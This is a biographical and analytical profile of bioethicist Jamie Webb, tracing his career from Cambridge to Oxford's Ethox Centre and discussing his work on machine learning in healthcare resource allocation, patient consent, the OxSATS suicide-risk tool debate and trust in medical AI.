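# Jamie Webb: career and work on the ethics of AI in healthcare

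## Who Jamie Webb is and how his career has run

Jamie Webb is a British bioethicist who studies the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare and the ethics of infectious disease. He wrote his PhD at the University of Edinburgh on the role AI might play in deciding who gets scarce medical care. He is now a postdoctoral researcher at the Ethox Centre, a bioethics research centre at the University of Oxford. Before the PhD, he studied philosophy at Cambridge, taught for two years in a secondary school in England and took a master's degree in bioethics at New York University (NYU).

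His main subject has been healthcare resource allocation, the question of who gets care, such as organs, ventilators or vaccines, when there is not enough for everyone. Hospitals and governments can now draw on clinical prediction models for these decisions. These models use statistics or machine learning to estimate a patient's chance of a future health outcome. If two patients need the last intensive care bed, for example, a hospital could use a model to estimate each one's chance of surviving with it, then give the bed to the patient with the better chance. Webb (2025) writes in *Healthcare Resource Allocation, Machine Learning, and Distributive Justice* that a significant number of existing models could inform decisions about scarce resources.

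Some of these models are black boxes, meaning that people cannot trace how they turn inputs into an output, even when they know how accurate the model is. A doctor might then be unable to tell the patient who lost the bed why the model produced that estimate. Webb has approached such problems partly through philosophical argument alone and partly through empirical bioethics, which combines philosophical analysis with data about people's views and experience, such as interviews.

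Jamie Webb is a common enough name that records under it need checking. *Towards an ethics of vigilance in public health* (2026), which Webb wrote alone, gives his Ethox address and his ORCID, 0000-0002-6282-6487, a permanent number that distinguishes researchers with the same name. His staff profile at Oxford Population Health, the department that houses Ethox, lists the same paper and a career that runs back through Edinburgh and NYU to Pembroke College, Cambridge. A University of Edinburgh student profile from the first year of his PhD lists the same college, degrees and New York job. The records therefore belong to one person, although only the matching biographies connect the ORCID to Edinburgh.

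PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists the University of Sussex as the author's affiliation for Webb's *Machine learning, healthcare resource allocation, and patient consent* (2024), but none of his biographies mentions Sussex. The paper is his, since Oxford Population Health includes it among his publications. The most likely explanation is a mix-up with a namesake's author account, though nothing confirms it.

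### Cambridge, teaching and New York

Webb's *Curriculum Vitae*, which he wrote around the time he started at Edinburgh in 2020, gives the fullest account of his early years. He studied at Pembroke College from 2011 to 2015, earning a BA in Philosophy with an upper second and an MSci in History and Philosophy of Science with a first. The college made him a Foundation Scholar in 2015 for academic achievement. He says his MSci research paper got the highest mark in his cohort.

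He then joined Teach First, a programme that places graduates in schools and trains them as teachers while they work. From 2015 to 2017 he taught English and philosophy at the Isle of Portland Aldridge Community Academy, on the south coast of England. In his first year there he earned a Post Graduate Certificate in Education from the University of Exeter. He also compiled and analysed data on more than 500 pupils in seven year groups, which the school used to plan help for individual pupils. After leaving the school he designed teaching materials for the campaigns of Citizens UK, a community-organising charity.

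Webb turned to bioethics quickly, though his profiles don't explain why. In 2018 he published a paper on placebo-controlled drug trials in developing countries and moved to NYU for an MA in Bioethics, which he finished in 2019. He was supported there by a Fulbright Postgraduate Award, part of an exchange programme sponsored by the US government. He held the "All Disciplines" award, which he describes as the most competitive graduate scholarship on offer, and which the British Schools and Universities Foundation co-sponsored. NYU also gave him a scholarship.

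The first sign of Webb's interest in data ethics also dates from NYU, where in 2019 he was course assistant for Daniel Fogal's undergraduate class on the ethics of big data, grading students' work and giving them feedback. That July he was a visiting researcher at the American University of Beirut. Working under Thalia Arawi, he prepared a report on how the Lebanese media cover bioethics and presented it to academics, clinicians and a representative of the country's health ministry.

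Webb then worked for a year, from 2019 to 2020, as a research associate in the Division of Medical Ethics at NYU's medical school. He managed a working group on gene therapy for children and was one of the lead organisers of a January 2020 conference on giving patients experimental medicines outside clinical trials. In 2020 he also co-wrote two papers on choosing who gets an unapproved COVID-19 drug when the company has only a few doses. His interest in allocation therefore predates his published work on AI.

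From 2019 he also sat on the institutional review board of Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, as a non-scientist member. Such boards decide whether research on human subjects meets ethical and legal standards. This is the only post in his record that gave him a direct say in whether particular research went ahead.

### The Edinburgh PhD

The University of Edinburgh set the topic of Webb's PhD before he arrived. In *EFI announces PhD studentships funded by investment firm Baillie Gifford*, the university's Edinburgh Futures Institute invited applications for five places starting in 2020, each with a set subject, a stipend, tuition fees and a research budget. One subject was AI and ethical decision making in healthcare, and the others concerned farming, education, credit decisions and sex robots. Webb took the healthcare project and kept its name, with "AI" spelled out, as the working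 title of his thesis, "Artificial intelligence and ethical decision making in a resource-limited health care environment".

The five students were the first cohort of the Centre for Technomoral Futures, which the Institute launched on 27 August 2020. The centre works on the ethics of AI and other data-driven technologies. Its name refers to the aim of joining technical and moral knowledge, which universities usually develop separately, according to the launch notice, Data-Driven Innovation's *EFI launches Centre for Technomoral Futures*. Baillie Gifford, a global investment firm, supports the centre with a ten-year gift. According to Scottish Financial News' *First appointment made to professorial chair supported by Baillie Gifford*, the firm had already pledged £5 million for Edinburgh research into emerging technologies, including a professorship for Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology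 who came from Santa Clara University in California in February 2020. Vallor was the centre's founding director. She and Emily Sullivan are now listed as co-directors in Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Centre for Technomoral Futures*.

The centre gave its students mentoring and a shared programme, while the university's schools supervised them. According to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Jamie Webb*, Webb's supervision was shared by the Usher Institute, which works on population health and health data, and the Centre for Biomedicine, Self and Society, which studies medicine through ethics and the social sciences. Webb had trained as a philosopher, but this arrangement placed him in a health-data department, and the Usher Institute (2024) described him as a PhD candidate in Medical Informatics.

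It is less certain who supervised Webb. When the Edinburgh Futures Institute advertised the place, it attached two academics to the healthcare project, Ewen Harrison of the Usher Institute and Sarah Cunningham-Burley of the Centre for Biomedicine, Self and Society. They are the obvious candidates, and a degree in Medical Informatics would fit a lead supervisor at the Usher Institute, because the Futures Institute's rule was that each student would graduate from the lead supervisor's school. But the advertisement shows only what Edinburgh planned before it had chosen a student, and Webb's later profiles mention the Usher Institute and the Centre without naming anyone. Vallor headed his cohort's programme, but no public record describes her as his supervisor.

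The subject of Webb's PhD was set in advance, but he had room to choose how to study it, and his plans seem to have narrowed. In his first year, the University of Edinburgh listed his interests as the relationship between data and ethical frameworks for allocation, and the possibilities for "deliberative democratic decision making" about AI in health systems. Deliberative methods bring members of the public together to learn about a question, discuss it and reach a considered view. In September 2024 the Usher Institute still described a project with three parts: philosophical bioethics, qualitative interviews and public deliberation. Oxford Population Health's short profile, written after he finished the PhD, mentions only the philosophy and the interviews. The simplest explanation is that Webb dropped the deliberative part or never got to it, though the profile may just have left it out.

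Webb explained his reasons for the project in *Jamie's Journey*, an undated article published by the Centre for Technomoral Futures at the end of his time there. He said that machine learning in healthcare was "surrounded by immense hype", while its benefits for patients were often uncertain and it had harmed some of them. He also wanted to learn qualitative research, so he interviewed patients and healthcare staff with first-hand experience of high-stakes allocation.

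Besides doing his PhD at Edinburgh, Webb lectured law undergraduates on the fundamentals of bioethics and tutored philosophy students in a course on morality and value. From 2021 until July 2022 he was also a researcher on the UK Pandemic Ethics Accelerator, a project on the ethics of the COVID-19 response.

The date of the degree is uncertain too. The Usher Institute dates the project from 2020 to 2024 and still called him a candidate in September 2024. By the time of *Jamie's Journey* he had submitted the thesis, published two of its chapters as journal articles and accepted the job at Oxford. The vigilance paper, accepted in January 2026, lists him as "Dr Jamie Webb", so Edinburgh had presumably awarded the doctorate by then. No entry for the thesis has turned up in the Edinburgh Research Archive, the university's online repository, so its final title, abstract and award date are unconfirmed.

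### Oxford

Webb's post at Oxford is in ethics and infectious diseases. He works with Michael Parker, the director of Ethox, in the Oxford-Johns Hopkins Global Infectious Disease Ethics Collaborative (GLIDE). The university describes GLIDE as a platform for identifying and analysing ethical issues in infectious disease treatment and research, and in preparing for and responding to outbreaks. Wellcome, the British health research charity, funds GLIDE and also supported Webb's vigilance paper.

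The American partner is the Berman Institute of Bioethics at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. Oxford Population Health says that Webb "will also have a residency period" there, but gives no dates. The University of Oxford recruited for the same kind of post a year after his, in *Researcher in Ethics and Infectious Disease* (2025), and asked for at least four weeks in Baltimore, which suggests roughly how long Webb's residency might be.

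It is unclear how long Webb will stay at Oxford. In 2024 the University of Oxford advertised a two-year fixed-term postdoctoral post in ethics and infectious disease, within GLIDE and with a visit to the Berman Institute. Applications closed on 5 September 2024. This may be the post Webb holds, since the title, the collaborative and the timing all match his. If so, and if he started within a few months, his term would run out around the end of 2026 or in early 2027 unless Oxford extended it. He was still in post at Oxford Population Health in June 2026.

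He is also a researcher on the Oxford Martin Programme on Digital Pandemic Preparedness. The only source for this role is the Oxford Martin School's *Dr Jamie Webb*, and his department's profile does not mention it, so it is hard to tell how much of his time it takes.

Some biographies have not been updated since the move. In September 2026, the page *Jamie Webb* still described him as a PhD student at the Centre for Technomoral Futures. The centre's *PhD Fellows* page now lists him among its alumni, but the entry under his name still describes the PhD in the present tense.

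His job title also describes only part of his work. Of the five recent publications that Oxford Population Health lists, only the vigilance paper is about public health and infectious disease. The other four are about AI in healthcare or tools that predict a patient's risk, and the Oxford Martin School says much of his work is on "the ethics of algorithmic healthcare".

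## Arguments about algorithms and scarce care

Webb is the sole author of two papers on machine learning and allocation. They are probably the two thesis chapters that he published as articles, since both cover the topic of his PhD and came out as he was finishing it. The Centre for Technomoral Futures did not give the chapters' titles. In the papers' public abstracts, Webb sets out his questions more fully than his answers. A short comment on suicide risk that he co-wrote in 2026 is public in full, and in it he argues for a position.

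### Distributive justice and four design choices

In a 2025 paper in the *American Philosophical Quarterly*, Webb argues that theories of distributive justice, which concern how benefits and burdens should be shared, matter to the design and use of any model that could help decide who gets scarce care. He thinks writers on the ethics of machine learning in healthcare have paid these theories too little attention. They have written a great deal about algorithmic fairness, usually meaning whether a model treats groups alike, for example by predicting as accurately for women as for men.

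Even if a hospital's model is fair in the sense that it predicts survival equally well for every ethnic group, the hospital must still decide whether it is just to give a bed to the patient most likely to survive. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (Savulescu, 2025) compares theories that answer this differently. A utilitarian would produce as much health as possible, often measured in quality-adjusted life years. The philosopher John Harris replied that everyone wants the longest and best life they can get, and that justice means treating those claims equally. Harris also proposed that resources should go towards giving everyone a "fair innings", then about 70 years of life, which would favour a patient of 40 over one of 80.

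Webb identifies four places where such theories matter: the model's target variable, its socio-technical context, its input variables, and who is included in the datasets used to train and validate it. He only names them in the abstract, but transplant medicine illustrates why each is important.

The target variable is the quantity a model is built to predict. Many transplant units rank liver patients by the MELD score, which uses three blood tests to estimate how urgently someone needs a liver. The UK ranks most patients by a Transplant Benefit Score, which uses 21 facts about the recipient and seven about the donor to estimate how much survival the patient would gain. Researchers have proposed AI models for both targets, according to Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023), in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*

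An example with invented numbers, which are not Webb's, shows how much depends on the target. One liver is available and two patients could use it.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of death within a year without a transplant | 85% | 30% |
| Expected life without a transplant | 0.5 years | 3 years |
| Expected life with a transplant | 4.5 years | 18 years |
| Life-years gained | 4 | 15 |

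Patient A comes first if the model predicts the risk of death without a transplant, but Patient B comes first if it predicts life-years gained. Both predictions could be perfectly accurate, so someone still has to decide whether the liver should go to the person in most danger or to the person who would gain most from it. Timing also matters, because Patient B has a 70% chance of living through the year, when another liver may come, while Patient A will probably die without this one.

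Heart transplants raise the same problem. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) treats survival on the waiting list and life-years gained as separate measures, because a very sick patient may live only a short time after the operation. *Aligning Data-Driven Predictors with Allocation* (2026) argues that an accurate predictor can still produce poor allocations, and estimates that closing this gap could yield nearly 50,000 extra life-years annually in the United States. That estimate takes life-years as the goal, the kind of choice Webb treats as a matter of distributive justice. A badly chosen target can also harm a particular group. Optum's software underestimated Black patients' needs because it used cost as a stand-in for need, a case Webb and his co-authors discuss in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*.

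A model's socio-technical context is the set of people, rules and institutions around it. In the UK, patients on a "super-urgent" list are offered livers first, so the benefit score ranks only the remaining patients. Where units use MELD, clinicians and committees adjust the ranking for things the score leaves out. This allows for useful judgement, but Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues warn that it also risks inconsistency, bias and manipulation. Two health systems could therefore use the same model and give the same liver to different patients.

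Input variables are the facts about a patient that go into the model. In the same study, most of the 172 UK respondents thought that gender and social disadvantage should not affect a patient's priority for a liver, though they accepted age and likely future drinking as factors. But a fact that people think should not affect priority may still make predictions more accurate. When it does, designers must either let it influence who gets a liver or accept worse predictions, and some patients may miss out on a liver because of the errors.

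A model learns only from the people in its dataset. If developers use only past transplant recipients, they have no outcomes for people whom doctors never put on the waiting list, and the model may be least reliable for patients who already had poor access to care. Similarly, a model trained on past committee decisions can reproduce the committees' biases.

Webb ends the paper with procedural recommendations for taking the four points into account, but the abstract does not list these recommendations. The word "procedural" suggests that he advises developers and health systems on how to make these choices without telling them which theory of justice to adopt. Such advice is needed. *Beyond generic principles* (2026) reports that machine-learning models consistently predict transplant outcomes better than the older scores, but that much of the work of turning them into ethically governed allocation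 systems remains.

### Consent and the right to know

In his 2024 paper in *The New Bioethics*, Webb shifts his focus from the designers of a model to the patients it ranks. He writes that bioethicists had mostly asked how machine learning affects informed consent when a black box makes a diagnosis or recommends a treatment, and had done little work on models that help decide who gets care. The same emphasis persists in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), which finds issues of consent in AI-supported diagnosis and AI-recommended treatment, neither of which is the allocation of care.

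Consent may have no place in allocation. A surgeon needs a patient's consent to transplant a liver, but a hospital could hardly ask patients to agree to their place in the queue, because moving one patient up moves another down. In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) think consent suits choices that depend on a patient's own values, such as whether to use a mental health chatbot before booking therapy, but not features of a hospital that nobody can opt out of, such as software that warns staff about patients at high risk of sepsis. Those features have to meet standards of safety and justice whether or not anyone agrees to them. A model that ranks patients looks much more like the sepsis software.

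Consent still matters before and after patients are ranked. They agree to join a waiting list, accept or refuse an organ, and choose among the remaining treatments when the scarce one goes to someone else. Suppose a model ranks a patient too low to get an intensive care bed, and her doctor recommends care on an ordinary ward as if it were the best treatment for her. She agrees without knowing that scarcity shaped the advice. Preventing this may be the best reason to tell patients about the model, and it applies even if they have no right to refuse the ranking.

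Webb also examines how different forms of opacity could be a barrier to consent in different settings. He does not name the forms in the abstract, but the example suggests some. The patient on the ordinary ward does not know that a model played any part, and her doctor could simply tell her. A company might keep a simple formula secret, and the hospital could demand to see it. With a true black box, even the doctor cannot explain the score, so telling the patient about it gives her little basis for consent.

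Webb asks whether a patient could challenge the ranking in a principled way if a black box produced it. Without seeing inside the model, she can still point out that the hospital recorded the wrong blood result, or object that ranking by life-years gained is unjust to older people, as long as she knows the inputs and the target. It is much harder for her to show that the model weighed correct data badly in her case. She would also need to compare herself with the patients above her, whose records are confidential. *"Just" accuracy?* (2022) concludes that using opaque algorithms to allocate scarce care is problematic but may be justifiable in some circumstances if they are highly accurate.

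In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2024), the philosopher Joshua Hatherley denies that doctors have to tell patients about machine learning at all. He rejects four arguments for a duty to disclose: that the systems put patients at risk, that secrecy violates their rights, that the information is material to their decisions, and that their autonomy depends on it. He argues that hospitals should fix an unreliable system or stop using it, and that warning patients does not make it acceptable. He adds that people do not expect doctors to disclose their own implicit biases. Against the rights argument, he objects that if patients could refuse machine learning because of rational worries about its effects on society, they could refuse far too many other practices. He also fears that hospitals and developers would use disclosure to escape accountability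 for harm.

On its face, Hatherley's argument covers allocation. He limits it to systems that support clinicians' decisions and do not keep learning once in use. One of his examples is a model that predicts whether an intensive care patient will die within 30 days, a prediction that could help decide who gets a bed. Parts of his case are even stronger for allocation. A right to refuse makes little sense for a ranking, since the hospital would still have to place the patient somewhere in the queue. Telling the patient about an unjust ranking also does not make it just, a point on which Spector-Bagdady and London would agree.

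But the argument does not settle the question of disclosure in allocation. Hatherley's remedy for a risky system is to test and correct it before doctors use it, and testing cannot remove the value judgement in a target variable. Patient A loses the liver under a life-years target even if the model works perfectly. Her complaint is about justice, and none of the four arguments, as Hatherley sets them out, starts from a losing patient's need to contest the decision. He also asks only whether an individual clinician does wrong by staying silent. A health service could owe the public an account of how it ranks people even if no doctor has to raise the subject with patients. Organ allocation policies are generally public already, and Hatherley could accept all of these points without giving up his thesis.

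### The dispute over OxSATS

Webb's 2026 comment is about OxSATS, a tool already available online that estimates the chance that someone who has come to hospital after self-harm will die by suicide within six or 12 months. Its developers built it from the records of 53,172 patients in Sweden and used conventional statistics to choose its 11 items, which include age, sex and psychiatric history. Users can see how it scores risk, so it is not a black box.

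In *A clinician's guide to probabilistic suicide risk prediction tools* (2025), the psychiatrists Cockburn and Large urged clinicians to treat OxSATS with significant caution. They invented eight patients and ran each through the online calculator. A 13-year-old girl who had attempted suicide scored 0.0%, and a young man who probably had emerging schizophrenia scored 0.3%. They feared that overstretched services would use such scores to turn away people who badly needed help. In two otherwise identical cases, a man of 65 scored 3.2% and a woman of 25 scored 0.9%, so services that followed the tool would tend to put older men ahead of younger women.

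Webb and Seena Fazel replied in the same journal, the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, in March 2026. Fazel is a professor of forensic psychiatry at Oxford. He helped develop OxSATS, as he, Runeson and colleagues state in a companion reply, *Risks and benefits of probabilistic suicide risk tools*. The accepted manuscript of his comment with Webb has no declaration of interests, though the journal may have added one on publication. No source identifies Webb as a member of the development team. Large, on the other side of the debate, declared that he had given evidence in legal matters following suicides.

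In the manuscript *The ethics of probabilistic suicide risk prediction models*, Webb and Fazel argue that their opponents confuse predictions with decisions. They say people should judge a prediction by its accuracy and an allocation by distributive justice. If older men are at higher risk, a model that reflects this is not biased. Whether services should still give some lower-risk patients priority remains an open question. They might favour women because health services have long neglected women's mental health, or young people because preventing their deaths saves more years of life. These questions would arise without OxSATS, and the tool may help by making explicit the weight that clinicians already give to age and sex.

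Their second argument is that when care is scarce, a patient who could benefit from it but does not get it has not necessarily suffered an injustice, just as not everyone on a transplant list can have an organ. It is unjust when someone with a weaker claim gets the resource instead. Webb and Fazel grant that society may be spending too little on mental health, but they write that "OxSATS does not create this scarcity." They also agree that it would be wrong to use a low score to deny the young man an assessment. They consider this a misuse of a tool meant to advise clinicians, and think that whether it happens in practice needs to be investigated.

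The charge of confusion is only partly fair. Cockburn and Large accept that the older man is at higher risk, but they worry about what services would do with the numbers. They call for open discussion among professionals, patients and funders before anyone introduces such a tool. Both sides want clinicians to stay in charge, and neither wants a low score to rule out care for a patient. They disagree most about how stretched services will behave, and there is little evidence on that. Ryland and Fazel, in *Testing acceptability of suicide risk assessment tools using robust methods*, cite a study in which 15 clinicians tried OxSATS on invented cases. The clinicians liked its ease of use and objectivity, but the study also identified a risk of relying on it too much.

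The two sides also quote different accuracy figures, which are compatible because they use different cut-offs. Cockburn and Large report that at a cut-off of 2%, the tool missed more than half of the patients who later died by suicide, and only about 25 in every 1,000 patients above the cut-off died that way. Fazel and colleagues answer that at the study's main cut-off of 1%, the tool identified 82% of those who died by suicide. At that cut-off, it also flagged 46% of the patients who did not die by suicide, according to HealthDay's *Assessment Tool Developed for Predicting Suicide Risk After Self-Harm* (2023). Fazel and colleagues recommend no fixed cut-off, but a service with too few places has to choose one, and any choice will either miss many deaths or flag many patients who would not die by suicide.

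The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends against suicide risk assessment tools, partly because services might use them to deny care. In *Health Justice, Resource Allocation, and Age in Suicide Risk Assessment*, Hart, Lignou and Fazel argue for reconsidering this advice. Hart and Lignou work at Ethox, like Webb, and their argument about scarcity is close to his. They point out that services already deny care to some people, so the tools should be judged on whether they would choose better than clinicians do alone. In the year after an emergency visit for self-harm in England, men aged 55 and over die by suicide at about 17 times the rate of women aged 15 to 24, yet older people are less likely to get a specialist referral.

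Webb's 2025 paper gives a reason to doubt the sharp line he and Fazel draw between prediction and allocation. If distributive justice bears on the choice of target variable, it bears on prediction too. OxSATS predicts death by suicide, for which older men are at higher risk, but Hart and colleagues note that younger women are at higher risk of repeating self-harm. A tool that predicted repeat self-harm might put the woman of 25 ahead of the man of 65, much as the two liver patients swapped places. Neither prediction would show which of them would benefit more from treatment. The UK's liver score estimates how much a patient would gain from a transplant, whereas OxSATS gives a single estimate of risk, based on patients who had received whatever care Swedish hospitals offered. Cockburn and Large object that some of these patients may have been at low risk because that care worked, and Webb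 and Fazel do not answer this objection.

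## What interviews and an expert panel add on trust

In his papers on justice and consent, Webb reasons about what patients might want to know or object to. For his PhD, he also interviewed patients and staff who had lived through allocation decisions. Oxford Population Health says the interviews informed his recommendations for designing AI used in allocation.

Neither Oxford nor the Centre for Technomoral Futures says how many people Webb interviewed, what kind of care they needed or provided, what he asked or what they told him. None of the recent publications on his Oxford profile is an article about the interviews. It is unclear whether the interviews changed his recommendations or mostly confirmed what he already thought.

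The choice of interviewees still matters. Surveys often ask the public to imagine ranking patients for an organ, while someone who has waited for one knows what it is like to be ranked. But patients who died waiting cannot be interviewed, so a study like this will tend to over-represent those who did better. Even if every interviewee agreed about who should come first, Webb would still need to argue that a hospital ought to act on their view.

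*Ethical implications of AI-driven clinical decision support systems on healthcare resource allocation* (Yüksel Elgin and Elgin, 2024) describes a comparable study in much more detail, but the researchers interviewed no patients. They spoke by video to 23 professionals in Turkey: ten doctors, six nurses, four administrators and three medical ethicists. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and covered themes fixed in advance, which left less room for surprises. All the participants knew something about AI decision support, though they did not need to have used it for resource allocation.

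### The Lausanne panel

Webb's published work on trust in AI comes from a panel he joined during his PhD. In September 2022 he took part in a three-day workshop at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, a technical university in Switzerland. Georg Starke and 17 co-authors, including Webb, published the result, *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in February 2025. They think that users' low trust is holding back medical AI, and that researchers cannot do much about it while computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists mean different things by "trust".

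The 18 authors made up the panel. Five of them organised the workshop and chose the others, inviting some for their expertise and picking the rest from people who answered a call for abstracts. Eight members had a background in philosophy, six in computer science, five in ethics and four in medicine, with some counted more than once. Sixteen were based in Europe and two in North America, although the panel's allocation case comes from the United States.

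People who think "trust in AI" is a confused idea are unlikely to apply to a workshop on it, and the authors admit that their recruitment favoured those who find the idea useful. The panel included no patients, nurses or hospital administrators, and the authors did not test their conclusions on patients. The paper is therefore evidence of what a group of specialists could agree on, and it does not measure what makes patients trust AI.

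At the workshop, panel members discussed what trust means, agreed on a framework for analysing it and chose five cases that everyone considered representative and distinct. Small groups, each with one leader, then wrote up the cases. Finally, the authors compared the cases, commented in writing and approved a paper that Starke had drafted. They don't mention a vote on the conclusions, so it is hard to tell whether members strongly agreed or just didn't object.

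Felix Gille, another of the organisers, proposed the framework. It has five parts:

- **Environment:** the setting in which people use the system.
- **Actors:** the people and institutions involved.
- **Frame:** the history, values, fears and public debate that shape how people see the system.
- **Cause:** what makes the system trustworthy.
- **Effect:** what happens when people trust it.

For software that reads X-rays, the environment is a radiology department and the main actors are its medical staff. The frame includes talk of AI replacing radiologists. Accuracy is a cause of trust. One effect of trust is that doctors accept the software, though they may lose some of their own skill as a result.

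The panel applied the framework to five uses of AI.

| Use | Example | Who might trust it | What could support trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis | Software that reports on chest X-rays | Medical staff | Accuracy, openness about design, human skill |
| Risk prediction | Early warning of circulatory failure in intensive care | Doctors and nurses | Accuracy, fairness, a randomised trial |
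| Public health surveillance | EPIWATCH, a website that looks for signs of outbreaks | Health officials, policymakers and the public | Past accuracy, endorsement by authorities |
| Assistive technology | A robotic hand brace controlled by brain signals | Stroke patients and rehabilitation experts | Accuracy, privacy, long-term technical support |
| Resource allocation | Optum's software for directing extra care | Health systems, clinicians and patients | Reliability, openness about design choices |

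The last column shows a weakness in the framework. The panel defines "cause" as what makes a system trustworthy, but then uses the word for anything that leads people to trust a system. An endorsement by a health ministry could persuade the public to trust a website without improving its warnings.

The panel did agree on a minimal definition of trust. Trusting an AI system in healthcare means giving it discretionary power over a specific task. The X-ray software, for example, sorts scans into normal and possibly abnormal, reports on the normal ones by itself and sends the others to a radiologist. A hospital that accepts those reports without a second look is trusting the software only to clear normal scans. In a test on about 10,000 X-rays from Finland, the software flagged 99.8% of the abnormal scans but cleared only 36.4% of the normal ones. It would therefore seldom miss a problem, but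 radiologists would still have to read most of the normal scans.

Giving up control is risky, so the panel wants people to promote only warranted trust, which is trust in a system that is trustworthy. A hospital's trust in the X-ray software is probably warranted if it is based on how well the software has performed on the hospital's own patients, but may not be if it is based on a sales presentation. People can also fail to trust a system that is trustworthy, which the panel calls "unwarranted distrust". The intensive care system predicted 90% of circulatory failures in its test data, and 82% of them more than two hours ahead, so a doctor who ignored all its warnings because they came from a machine would be making this mistake.

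### How Optum's software underrated Black patients

Webb led the writing of the resource-allocation case, though its conclusions belong to the whole panel, which approved the paper. The case is about software from Optum, an American health services company. Hospitals used it to predict which patients would need the most care, so they could give those patients extra help. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Science* that the software gave Black patients lower risk scores than White patients who were equally sick.

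The software used healthcare costs as a stand-in for need, but equally sick people do not always receive equally expensive care. In an invented example, two patients have the same illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and will cost $12,000 next year, while the other struggles to get appointments and will cost $7,000. If the hospital offers extra help to everyone with predicted costs above $10,000, only the first patient gets it, even though the second may need it more. When Black patients are more often in the second position, the software underestimates their need as a group.

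The software produced this result without using race as an input. It could also have predicted both patients' costs perfectly, so a hospital that checked only its accuracy would have found nothing wrong. In his 2025 paper, Webb treats this danger in choosing a target variable as a question of justice.

The 2019 findings describe the software as it was then. Obermeyer and colleagues later worked with the developer on a different target, which combined predicted costs with predicted health, and reported that this reduced the bias by 84%. The panel does not mention this change, but it supports the diagnosis, because changing the target removed most of the bias.

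Leaving out race now looks like an even weaker safeguard. The panel cites research in which deep learning models predicted patients' race from chest X-rays, hand X-rays and mammograms. Models could also identify race from redacted clinical notes, which human experts could not do. Developers who want to avoid discrimination therefore have to check how a system treats different groups, and may need data on race to do so.

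### What trust in a health system requires

Philosophers have usually analysed trust between two people. On a common account, a trustworthy person is reliable and has the right sort of motive, such as goodwill towards the person who trusts them. This fits a patient and her doctor fairly well. But a well-meaning doctor can still act on a score from software that a company designed and a hospital bought. The patient could be right that everyone involved means well and still be worse off.

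*Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* therefore draws on accounts of institutional trust, which emphasise openness, competence and reliability. It also uses the philosophers Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit's idea of trust responsiveness, according to which a trustworthy agent responds properly to the reasons others have for relying on it. An institution can do this without having feelings. Patients rely on hospitals to look after their health, so a hospital that adopts software like Optum's should do so to improve health, not to increase insurers' and health systems' profits by cutting costs.

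Good purposes would not have been enough in the Optum case, however, because the bias was unintentional and a hospital could have bought the software for good reasons. To respond properly to its patients' reliance, the hospital would also have to check whether the software finds the sickest people, and correct it or stop using it if it doesn't.

A harder problem is that people rely on a health system for different reasons. A patient relies on it to treat her, and everyone else relies on it to share care fairly. When only one bed is left, fairness may require the hospital to give it to someone else. Trust responsiveness does not settle whose reasons should come first. The hospital also needs a view about distributive justice, and two hospitals could take their patients' reliance equally seriously and still rank the patients differently.

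The panel's most practical claim is that clinicians and patients need openness about the choices and values that went into the design of a system like Optum's. It argues that they may not need internal transparency, meaning a view of how the algorithm turns inputs into scores, because this may not help them understand much. If Optum had published its whole formula, a patient might have followed every step without wondering whether cost was the right thing to predict. She would have learned more from being told that the score estimated her future medical bills.

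Disclosing the target would not have been enough either, because researchers had to compare the scores with how sick the patients were to find the bias. The panel therefore recommends that developers assess a system's likely impact while they design it, let auditors examine it once it is in use and follow regulation throughout its life. Although the panel thinks full access to the algorithm may be unnecessary, it says developers should ideally explain both the overall pattern of allocation and individual decisions.

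The professionals whom Yüksel Elgin and Elgin interviewed were generally comfortable with limited explanations for scheduling and stock control, but they wanted to understand an AI system's reasoning in detail when a decision directly affected patients or involved a serious trade-off. One neurologist wanted to be able to explain that reasoning to patients and colleagues. An oncologist worried about deferring to a system without knowing its limits or biases.

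These interviews do not refute the panel, since clinicians can want explanations that would do little to protect patients. The panel also cites evidence that doctors don't necessarily mind an unexplained diagnostic system if it has been properly validated. But a biopsy can later show that a diagnosis was wrong, while no such test can show whether the right person got a bed, so a doctor who has to justify a ranking to the patient who didn't get one has more reason to ask how the system reached it. The panel is probably right that openness about design comes first in a case like Optum's, but it has not shown that hospitals can do without other kinds of openness when a single decision may lead to someone's death.

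The panel concludes that institutions should focus on using AI in a trustworthy way rather than on increasing trust. Marketing could make patients more trusting without improving the software. This advice is sensible, but it changes the problem the paper began with. If users distrust medical AI because much of it has not earned their trust, their caution is reasonable, and the AI or the institution behind it needs fixing.

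### Whether trust is the right idea

Some critics think it is a category error to talk about trusting AI at all. The panel acknowledges several of them, including Hatherley, who also rejects a duty to disclose machine learning. They argue that trust involves expecting someone to act from goodwill or a sense of obligation. On this view, people can rely on software as they rely on a bridge, but they cannot trust it, because its failure would not betray them the way a friend's broken promise would. Talk of trust may also do harm if it leads patients to blame an algorithm for choices a company made.

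A separate workshop on medical AI in cancer imaging and genomics reached a similar position. Goisauf and colleagues (2025) report in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* that people judge tools by their reliability and credibility but ultimately place their trust in other people. The researchers still use the phrase "trustworthy AI", but treat trustworthiness as something that develops among people, institutions and technology rather than as a feature of the tool.

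The objection weakens the Lausanne panel's definition of trust more than its advice. Giving a system discretion over a task sounds a lot like relying on it, yet the panel also says that trust exposes people to betrayal, and it is unclear how software could betray anyone. The panel mostly addresses its advice about allocation to companies, hospitals and regulators, which do have obligations. A sceptic could accept nearly all of this advice by treating "trust in AI" as shorthand for trust in the people who build and run the system.

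Other philosophers keep the word "trustworthy" but think it only means "reliable". This view is attractive because a hospital can measure how often a system is right but has no comparable way to measure goodwill. These philosophers can also explain what went wrong with Optum's software. Its job was to find the patients with the greatest needs, and it was unreliable at that, even if it may have been reliable at predicting costs.

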